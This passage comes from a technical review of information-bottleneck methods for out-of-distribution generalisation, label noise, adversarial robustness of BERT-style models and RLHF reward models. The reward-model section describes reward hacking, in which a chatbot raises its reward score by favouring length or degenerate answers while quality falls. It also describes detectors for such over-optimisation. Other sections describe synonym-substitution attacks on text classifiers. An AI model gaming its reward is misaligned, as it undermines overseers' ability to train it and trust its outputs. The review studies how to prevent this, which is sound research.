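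| Dataset | Reliable features | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ten classes | Full | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, two classes | Partial | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | Full | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO objects on coloured backgrounds | Full | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

In the ten-class task, each digit had its own colour in nearly all training images and a random colour in the test images. The bottleneck raised test accuracy by about 11 percentage points. But a model trained on randomly coloured digits reached 99.0%, so the bottleneck recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost to the spurious colour.

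The two-class task is the colour-and-shape problem with real digits. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and colour agrees 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% in the test. IB-ERM's 50.2% is chance accuracy, so the model probably collapsed instead of learning the shape. IRM and IB-IRM scored well only when the penalty weights were chosen with data from the test environment. When Ahuja and colleagues chose the weights with data from the training environments, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%, because colour predicts the label in that validation data and models that use colour do better on it.

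The Terra Incognita result comes from one held-out camera location and three runs, and ERM's standard deviation was 4.4 points.

Results on a synthetic task with cows and camels on grass and sand raise doubts about the advice to use IB-IRM by default. With three training environments, ERM misclassified 42% of test examples and IRM 45%, while IB-ERM and IB-IRM made essentially no errors. With six environments, IB-ERM's error was 2% but IB-IRM's was 43%. The hyperparameter search covered only 20 random settings, which may be too few to tune IB-IRM's two penalties.

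### When the spurious feature is simpler

Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found cases where IB-IRM selects the spurious feature even though the reliable one is fully informative. In one, the reliable feature takes six equally likely values (−4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4), and its sign gives the label. The spurious feature takes one value per class, −1 or 1 in the first training environment and −0.5 or 0.5 in the second. Each feature classifies the training data perfectly, so the invariance constraint does not rule out either. The reliable feature has an entropy of 2.6 bits and the spurious one has 1 bit, so the bottleneck selects the spurious one. In the test environment the spurious feature's sign reverses, and every prediction is wrong.

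The example relies on a linear encoder. A nonlinear one could reduce the reliable feature to its sign, which also has 1 bit, but the bottleneck objective would then have the same value for both features, so it still would not favor the reliable one.

In a second example, all data points in a given training environment have the same label and the same value of the spurious feature. The spurious feature has zero entropy within each environment, so no feature can be more compressed by this measure.

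Deng and Jia prove that IB-IRM fails whenever a linear boundary on the spurious features separates the classes across all training environments and those features have lower entropy than the reliable ones. They argue that such separation is likely when there are many spurious dimensions and few environments, as with images.

Their remedy, a method called CSIB, relies on a person to detect spurious features. CSIB first trains a linear IB-ERM model and identifies which directions in the input the model uses. It then makes two altered versions of one training example, pushing those directions to a large negative value in one and a large positive value in the other while leaving everything else unchanged. A person labels both. If the labels match, the model was using a spurious feature, so CSIB deletes those directions and trains again. If they differ, it keeps the model. For the colour-and-shape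 problem, this amounts to showing someone the same shape in both colours and asking whether the label changes.

CSIB can work with a single training environment. Its guarantee also holds under a weaker condition than support overlap. Reliable features may take new values as long as every boundary that was optimal for them in training remains optimal. But the theory covers only linear models, and the altered inputs must make sense to a person.

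On a synthetic version of the first failure, with three training environments, CSIB's average error was 11%, while ERM's was 18% and IB-ERM's and IB-IRM's were both 50%. Adding a bottleneck clearly hurt here, because the reliable feature had a much wider margin between the classes and ordinary training tends to favour wide margins. CSIB did worse than IB-IRM on the scrambled version of the cow-and-camel task, also with three environments, where its error was 41% and IB-IRM's was 27%.

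On two-class coloured digits, ERM and IB-ERM scored 9.9%, IRM 20.4%, IB-IRM 43.8% and CSIB 60.0%. Only CSIB beat guessing, but it also received labels for altered images, which the other methods did not. Ahuja and colleagues had reported 67.7% for IB-IRM on nearly the same task, which again shows how much these results depend on the set-up.

### The case for keeping redundant features

Xie and Li (2024), in *Information Retention via Learning Supplemental Features*, argue that after a shift a model may need features that looked redundant in training. In their toy dataset, the sum of two inputs predicts the label perfectly, with 2 meaning true and 3 meaning false. Two other inputs predict it less well, so a bottleneck discards them. For a new example whose sum is 4, which never occurred in training, both discarded inputs indicate "true", but a compressed model can no longer use them.

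The same argument applies to colour and shape when colour is missing. On grey images, a model that kept only colour can do no better than chance, while one that also kept shape can reach 75%. Keeping shape does not help by itself when the colours reverse, because the model still gives colour more weight than shape.

Xie and Li's method trains a main code, then masks the 5% of each input to which the model's loss is most sensitive. It then trains a second code alongside the first, with a penalty on information available only from the masked part. The final prediction averages the outputs from both codes.

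To test the method under a shift, they trained language models on Yelp reviews, froze them, and fitted a new linear classifier to 1,000 labelled examples from each of seven other sentiment datasets. Their method beat an ordinary BERT model on all seven, by 0.3 to 2.9 points. VIB beat BERT on four and lost on three. Its largest loss was on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, where its accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 86.5% for BERT. These results are modest evidence that their method retains useful features. They don't show whether the original classifier would withstand the shift, because every model was given labels from the new domain.

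The method still uses compression, through a small VIB penalty on both codes. With 50 training examples from IMDB, a set of film reviews, removing that penalty lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 71.3%. On CIFAR-10, removing it made little difference and sometimes helped. Xie and Li suggest that compression suits text better than images because single words, unlike single pixels, carry meaning.

*Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* also argues that VIB discards subtle but useful features, because its penalty applies equally to every part of the code. It argues that Xie and Li's method, which is still built on VIB, has trouble distinguishing these features from noise.

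### Independent comparisons

Most independent comparisons test IRM without a bottleneck. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that trains models on some domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and tests them on another, such as sketches. Under equal conditions, none of the eight alternatives clearly beat a well-tuned ERM. Results also depended on how settings were chosen, with IRM averaging 66.0% when the validation data came from the training domains and 62.9% when each training domain in turn served as the validation set.

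Later papers report similar averages. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) gives 63.3% for ERM and 61.6% for IRM over five datasets, and *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives 70.9% for ERM and 70.6% for IRM over six. The two papers list identical figures for the datasets they share, so their results are not separate replications. On Terra Incognita, both list 46.1% for ERM and 47.6% for IRM, a much smaller gain than Ahuja and colleagues found at their single location.

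Medical studies report similar results. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), no method consistently beat ERM on chest X-rays from a new hospital, and many did significantly worse. Enforcing invariance could also significantly reduce performance when the new site did not differ from the old ones. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) concludes from one varied, well-labelled set of microscope images that carefully designed ERM training can be good enough.

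IRM does much better when researchers plant a shortcut in the training data and reverse it at test time. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) did this in nine text-classification settings. IRM beat ERM in all nine after the reversal, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training set. These tests contain the kind of unstable correlation that IRM is designed to reject, which a shift from photographs to sketches may not.

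There is less independent evidence about adding the bottleneck. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Yoshida and Naganuma in which IB-IRM's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy, was consistent across environments. This result supports the claim that the method learns something invariant, but a model can be well calibrated in every environment without being very accurate.

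### Wrong labels

The bottleneck objective rewards information about the training labels, even when some of them are wrong. Suppose there are two equally common classes and 20% of the training labels are flipped at random. A code that gives the true class contains 0.28 bits about the recorded labels, while one that memorises the recorded label of every training image contains 1 bit. On the training set, both codes contain 1 bit about the input, so they have the same compression penalty and the memorising code scores better at every β.

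More data makes random labelling mistakes harder to memorise. Systematic mistakes are worse because more data does not remove them. If annotators regularly label huskies as wolves, for example, the mistake is a real pattern in the data.

*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* also found that label noise can make VIB collapse. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise and β = 0.01, VIB scored 10.0%, which is chance, while an ordinary network scored 79.4%. The collapse must come from the approximation or the training, because the exact objective favors a code that gives the true class over a collapsed code at any β below about 0.22. Such a code would contain at least 0.74 bits about the noisy label and 3.3 bits about the input.

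The paper's own method, LaT-IB, learns a code S for clean labels and a code T for label noise. It minimises

−I(Y;S,T) + β I(X;S,T) + γ I(S;T|Y)

This objective treats S and T alike, so the training procedure has to give them different roles. LaT-IB first trains the S encoder on all the data, because networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones. It then trains S on examples that are probably clean, where the label fits the S code and the two codes are similar, and trains T on examples with the opposite pattern. In the last phase, each example's label loss comes from whichever code predicts its label better, while a discriminator helps keep the codes independent given the label.

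The table shows percentage accuracy on image datasets with real labelling errors. ELR+ and ProMix are methods for handling noisy labels, each followed here by VIB.

| Dataset | VIB | ELR+ then VIB | ProMix then VIB | LaT-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregated labels | 86.1 | 92.7 | 92.4 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 73.8 | 86.7 | 91.2 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-100N | 53.3 | 61.1 | 63.9 | 63.6 |
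| Animal-10N | 76.3 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 88.5 |

LaT-IB is far better than VIB on all four, but ProMix followed by VIB is ahead on the worst CIFAR-10 labels and marginally ahead on CIFAR-100N. The paper's theorem, which is meant to show why cleaning the labels first is inferior, gives a lower bound on how often the two approaches disagree but doesn't establish which is more accurate. If the cleaning step is deterministic, the bound is negative and so rules nothing out.

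It is unclear how much the bottleneck contributes to LaT-IB's accuracy. The paper reports that adding VIB after a label-cleaning method weakened the cleaning, but the main comparison doesn't include label-cleaning methods on their own. LaT-IB's accuracy also improved as β fell, which suggests that the gains come from sorting the examples and separating the codes rather than from compression. On Pubmed, a network of research papers, LaT-IB beat a graph version of the bottleneck by 9.5 points with 40% uniform label noise and by 3.4 points with clean labels, so some of its advantage there is unrelated to wrong labels.

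## Bottlenecks in language models, reward models and reinforcement learning

Pretraining on a large body of text gives a language model many features that are irrelevant to any particular task. A bottleneck might stop a classifier trained on few labelled examples from relying on those features. Researchers have tried placing the bottleneck after the last layer, where one vector can represent the whole sentence, and at the first layer, where each word has its own vector.

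### After the last layer

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, inserted a VIB layer between the language model BERT and the classifier. A small network turns BERT's sentence vector into the noisy code, and the noise is turned off at test time. Training also adjusts BERT, so the bottleneck can influence which features the model uses.

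The table shows results for the 110-million-parameter BERT on three small datasets, averaged over three runs. The middle column gives results for the same design without the compression penalty.

| Task | BERT | New layers, β = 0 | New layers with VIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (accuracy, %) | 87.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Rating similarity (correlation × 100) | 84.9 | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| Recognising implication (accuracy, %) | 67.9 | 69.6 | 70.5 |

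More than half of each gain remains at β = 0, where the noise fades and the new layers only shorten the sentence vector. Compression adds 0.5 to 0.9 points. On the implication task, the scores of the model without the penalty had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across runs, so three runs are too few to be sure of an effect this small.

The gains also shrank as the training set grew. On four larger datasets cut down to 200 examples, VIB raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.1 points. With 6,000 examples, the change was between −0.5 and +1.1 points, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did better than VIB on three of the four datasets. Results on images were similar, with the clearest gains from VIB at 1,000 training images or fewer.

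Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested whether VIB removes shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators who write the second sentence tend to leave clues to the answer in their choice of words. A classifier that reads only that sentence scores 62% on SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, compared with about 33% for guessing. The researchers argue that the clues are redundant once the code captures what both sentences mean, so compression should remove them. This is the fully informative case, in which Ahuja and colleagues showed that compression can help.

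When trained on 6,000 SNLI examples, models using VIB improved accuracy on 13 of 15 test sets, with an average gain of 5.5 points across all 15. Training on MNLI, a similar dataset, also led to improvements on 13, with an average gain of 3.8 points. However, the researchers chose the settings separately for each test set using labelled examples from it, which would not be available under an unknown shift. Weight decay gained only about 1 point under the same procedure, so tuning is unlikely to explain all of VIB's gains.

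A more specific test uses only the examples that a classifier gets wrong when it reads just the second sentence. If VIB works by removing shortcuts, it should help more on these examples than on the full test set. It did on SNLI, with gains of 2.6 points on these examples and 1.3 on the full set, but not on MNLI, where the gains were 1.4 and 1.9.

The researchers also froze the encoders and trained new classifiers to predict the label from the code of the second sentence alone. Accuracy on SNLI was 54% with BERT's encoder and 37% with VIB's, which is close to chance. But VIB's encoder was trained on pairs of sentences, so its code for a single sentence may be uninformative even if it still uses the shortcut on pairs.

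### On the word vectors

*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) puts the bottleneck at the start of the network to resist attacks that replace individual words. It penalises a CLUB estimate of how much information each word's vector contains about the word. A second term increases the estimated mutual information between the sentence vector and the vectors of selected words. InfoBERT selects these words by measuring how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each word's vector. It skips the most sensitive words, which an attacker would target, and the least sensitive, such as punctuation.

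Their theorem limits how much label information an attack can remove, and the limit gets tighter as the word vectors contain less information about the words. But the theorem assumes a deterministic encoder, so training can change the amount of this information only by making words start or stop sharing a vector. The researchers compute the penalty as if each vector had Gaussian noise of fixed size around it. This makes CLUB a measure of squared distance, so the penalty pulls the vectors towards each other. That might improve robustness, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

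They tested InfoBERT with TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms until a model changes its answer. They ran the attack on the ordinary versions of BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters, and RoBERTa-Large, a more heavily pretrained model with the same architecture. They then tested every model on the saved sentences. These are the accuracies on SNLI, in per cent:

| Sentences altered to fool | BERT | BERT with InfoBERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with InfoBERT |
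|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.0 | 36.7 | 56.6 | 59.8 |
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 44.9 | 45.4 | 19.4 | 42.5 |

InfoBERT's large gains, of 37 and 23 points, are on sentences altered to fool the same network without the defence. On sentences altered to fool the other network, it gained only 3.2 and 0.5 points. Ordinary BERT beat the defended RoBERTa on the sentences made to fool RoBERTa. Much of the apparent robustness may therefore come from an attack designed for one network working less well on another. A proper test would run TextFooler against the defended models.

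Adversarial NLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa, was harder. With ordinary training data, InfoBERT raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 33.2% to 36.2% and BERT's from 26.5% to 28.7%. Guessing would score about 33%. When the training data included examples of this kind, InfoBERT raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.3%, and the bottleneck penalty alone raised it to 56.2%. Adversarial training without a bottleneck also reached 56.2%, and adding InfoBERT to it gave 58.3%.

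InfoBERT also helped RoBERTa answer questions about passages with a distracting sentence added, raising RoBERTa's F1 score (the overlap between predicted and correct answers) from 72.9 to 78.5. This result is better evidence than the TextFooler gains because nobody chose the distractors to fool RoBERTa, which didn't exist when they were created in 2017.

### Adding total correlation

In *Improving Robustness and Generality of NLP Models Using Disentangled Representations*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2020) replaced the single code after the last layer with several, each of which predicts the label. They added a penalty on the codes' total correlation so that a changed word would be less likely to disrupt all of them. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after PWWS, an attack that substitutes synonyms.

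| Model and data | Ordinary | VIB | VIB with total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on SNLI, clean | 90.5 | 89.4 | 89.9 |
| BERT on SNLI, attacked | 43.1 | 56.5 | 62.4 |
| Convolutional network on film reviews, clean | 90.0 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| Convolutional network on film reviews, attacked | 18.1 | 36.1 | 40.2 |

Independence between the codes probably did not cause the extra gain. The penalty, as printed, measures the dependence between codes for a given input. If the encoder adds noise to each code independently, as in VIB, that quantity is always zero and the penalty has no effect. Yet accuracy under attack changed with the penalty's weight, so the implementation probably computed something else.

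The attack results also need a check for the effect of noise in the codes. PWWS chooses which words to replace by comparing the model's output probabilities. If the codes stay noisy during the attack, random variation in those probabilities can mislead the search, much as gradient obfuscation misleads attacks on images.

The method was also tested on domains absent from its training data. Across five tasks, VIB gained 0.1 to 1.1 points and the total-correlation version gained 0.5 to 2.4. One task was to detect fake restaurant reviews after training on hotel reviews. Its test set had only 400 reviews, so the 1.8-point gain amounts to about seven reviews.

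### Reward models and the problem of length

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Developers then train the chatbot to raise its score. After a while the score may keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. For example, people tend to prefer detailed answers, which are longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length itself.

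Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, added a bottleneck to the reward model. A language model encodes each answer as a noisy code of up to 128 numbers, and a small network turns the code into a reward r. The loss for a pair of answers is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + β [KL(preferred) + KL(rejected)]

where σ converts the difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Each KL term compares one answer's code with a standard normal. The stated objective penalises only residual information, like CEB, but the loss uses VIB's penalty.

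Length predicts the label in training, so it is a spurious feature rather than a nuisance, and the objective partly rewards keeping it. The threshold formula from Wu, Fischer and colleagues shows when compression would remove it. If the longer answer wins a fraction a of comparisons and no other feature predicts the label, the exact objective ignores length only when β is above (2a − 1)². At β = 0.1, InfoRM's best setting in one experiment, compression would remove length if longer answers win less than about 66% of the time. It would also remove a real but equally weak preference, such as one for politeness, at the same threshold.

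Miao and colleagues report that chatbots trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than chatbots trained with a standard reward model, and they present this as evidence that InfoRM removes length bias. But a chatbot that changed less during training for any reason might also write shorter answers. A more direct test would use InfoRM to score answers with the same content but different lengths.

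They also present a bound on the generalisation gap that is proportional to the square root of log I(X;Z). The bound is zero when I(X;Z) is 1 and undefined below that. It cannot be right as written, because the memorising encoder described earlier has at most 1 bit of information but a gap of 50 percentage points.

### InfoRM against its baselines

Nobody can measure true human preference at every step of training, so Miao and colleagues first ran an experiment in which a reward model with 7 billion parameters simulated human preferences. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and then used those to train a chatbot with 1.4 billion parameters. With the standard 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the simulated human score eventually fell while the reward model's own score rose. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when a quarter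 of the training labels were wrong.

In the main experiment, the chatbot and the reward model each had 7 billion parameters and learned from real human comparisons. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders. The table shows the percentage of times it preferred each chatbot's answers; the rest were ties. The KL penalty in the second row is a common safeguard that discourages large changes to the chatbot's original word probabilities.

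| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts: InfoRM, opponent | AlpacaFarm prompts: InfoRM, opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 54.5, 12.0 | 45.1, 23.5 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0, 19.5 | 38.5, 26.3 |
| Ensemble of reward models | 43.1, 23.8 | 37.3, 24.9 |
| WARM (averaged weights of several reward models) | 41.1, 25.5 | 30.3, 29.2 |

Miao and colleagues tried several learning rates and KL weights for the baselines and reported the strongest settings, which makes the comparison fairer. On AlpacaFarm, whose prompts are outside the training data, InfoRM and WARM nearly tied. The researchers also note that the wording of GPT-4's instructions affects the win rates.

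### Outliers as a warning sign

Over-optimised answers tend to have unusual codes in InfoRM. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to mark answers that were overcautious, off-topic or repetitive. On 16 datasets, the codes of these answers mostly lay far from those of answers written before reinforcement learning. Outliers in a standard reward model were a much less reliable sign of over-optimisation.

Their first detector groups the new answers into clusters. It measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest old answer, multiplies it by the cluster's size and adds up the results. On helpfulness prompts, this total jumped between steps 600 and 700 of training with the standard reward model. They propose stopping training when the total changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes.

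Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a code is from the average old code relative to the old codes' spread in that direction. Their detector measures the share of answers beyond a threshold distance that only 1% of old answers would exceed if the old codes were Gaussian. They also subtracted a multiple of this distance from the reward during training, a penalty they call IBL.

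A low detector reading is weak evidence that IBL works, because IBL directly penalises the distance that the detector measures. Distance also cannot distinguish bad answers from good ones that are unlike anything the chatbot wrote before. GPT-4's judgements of the finished chatbots are better evidence.

### The 2025 follow-up

The same six researchers wrote both papers, so the follow-up is not an independent test, but it covers four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred InfoRM to the standard reward model with a KL penalty in 62% to 71% of cases, and preferred the standard model with the penalty in 9% to 15%. The results were much closer on harmlessness prompts, as the percentages in the table show.

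| Language model | InfoRM wins, loses | InfoRM with IBL wins, loses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9, 28.4 | 42.8, 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6, 32.9 | 45.2, 20.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1, 27.3 | 42.1, 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7, 37.8 | 33.9, 27.1 |

Without IBL, InfoRM performed worse than the KL penalty on two of the four models. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remained on these prompts. The chatbot therefore needed a limit on how far training could change it, in addition to the bottleneck.

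Accuracy on fixed test pairs measures the reward model without a chatbot. On data like the training set, InfoRM and the standard reward model usually scored within half a point of each other. On RewardBench, a test set from other sources, InfoRM beat the standard model by 3.8 points with Llama2-7B, where the standard model scored 64.9%, but by only 1.2 points with Qwen2.5-7B, where the standard model scored 77.3%. The gain shrank steadily as the standard model's score rose, so it may be even smaller for stronger models.

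### Agents in unfamiliar levels

An agent in a game or simulation can memorise its training levels, much as a classifier can memorise its training images. In reinforcement learning, the reward replaces the label, and the penalty applies to the information the code contains about the agent's observations.

Noise harms reinforcement learning in a way it doesn't harm ordinary classification, because an agent collects its own training data, and noise that makes it act badly also gives it worse data to learn from. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, addressed this by applying noise selectively, which keeps its regularising effect but does less damage to the gradients. They argue that a bottleneck suits reinforcement learning because it works well with little data, which is all an agent has early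 in training.

Combining selective noise with an information bottleneck reportedly gave significantly better results than earlier methods on CoinRun, a platform game that tests agents on levels they have not seen. Because this result is for the two methods together, it does not show how much the bottleneck contributed.

*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) raised β gradually during training so that the agent could learn to act before compression became strong. Fischer and Alemi phased in CEB's penalty for a similar reason. The reinforcement-learning paper reports better generalisation in a maze and three simulated control tasks. In one, balancing a pole on a cart, the agent coped with test parameters more than ten times larger than those in training. Raising β also increased the noise in the code, so here too the effects of noise and compression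 are hard to separate.

### Summaries as bottlenecks

A language model that reasons at length can summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, which acts as a text bottleneck. *InftyThink+* (2026) uses the information-bottleneck objective to argue that such a model should learn to summarise through reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy another model's summaries, which may omit something it needs, and the loss doesn't depend on whether the summaries lead to the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own summaries, and its reward depends on the final answer.

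This is a sound reason to expect reinforcement learning to help, but it does not prove that copied summaries are worse. If the other model writes good summaries, copying them can preserve most of the useful information even though the loss never measures it.
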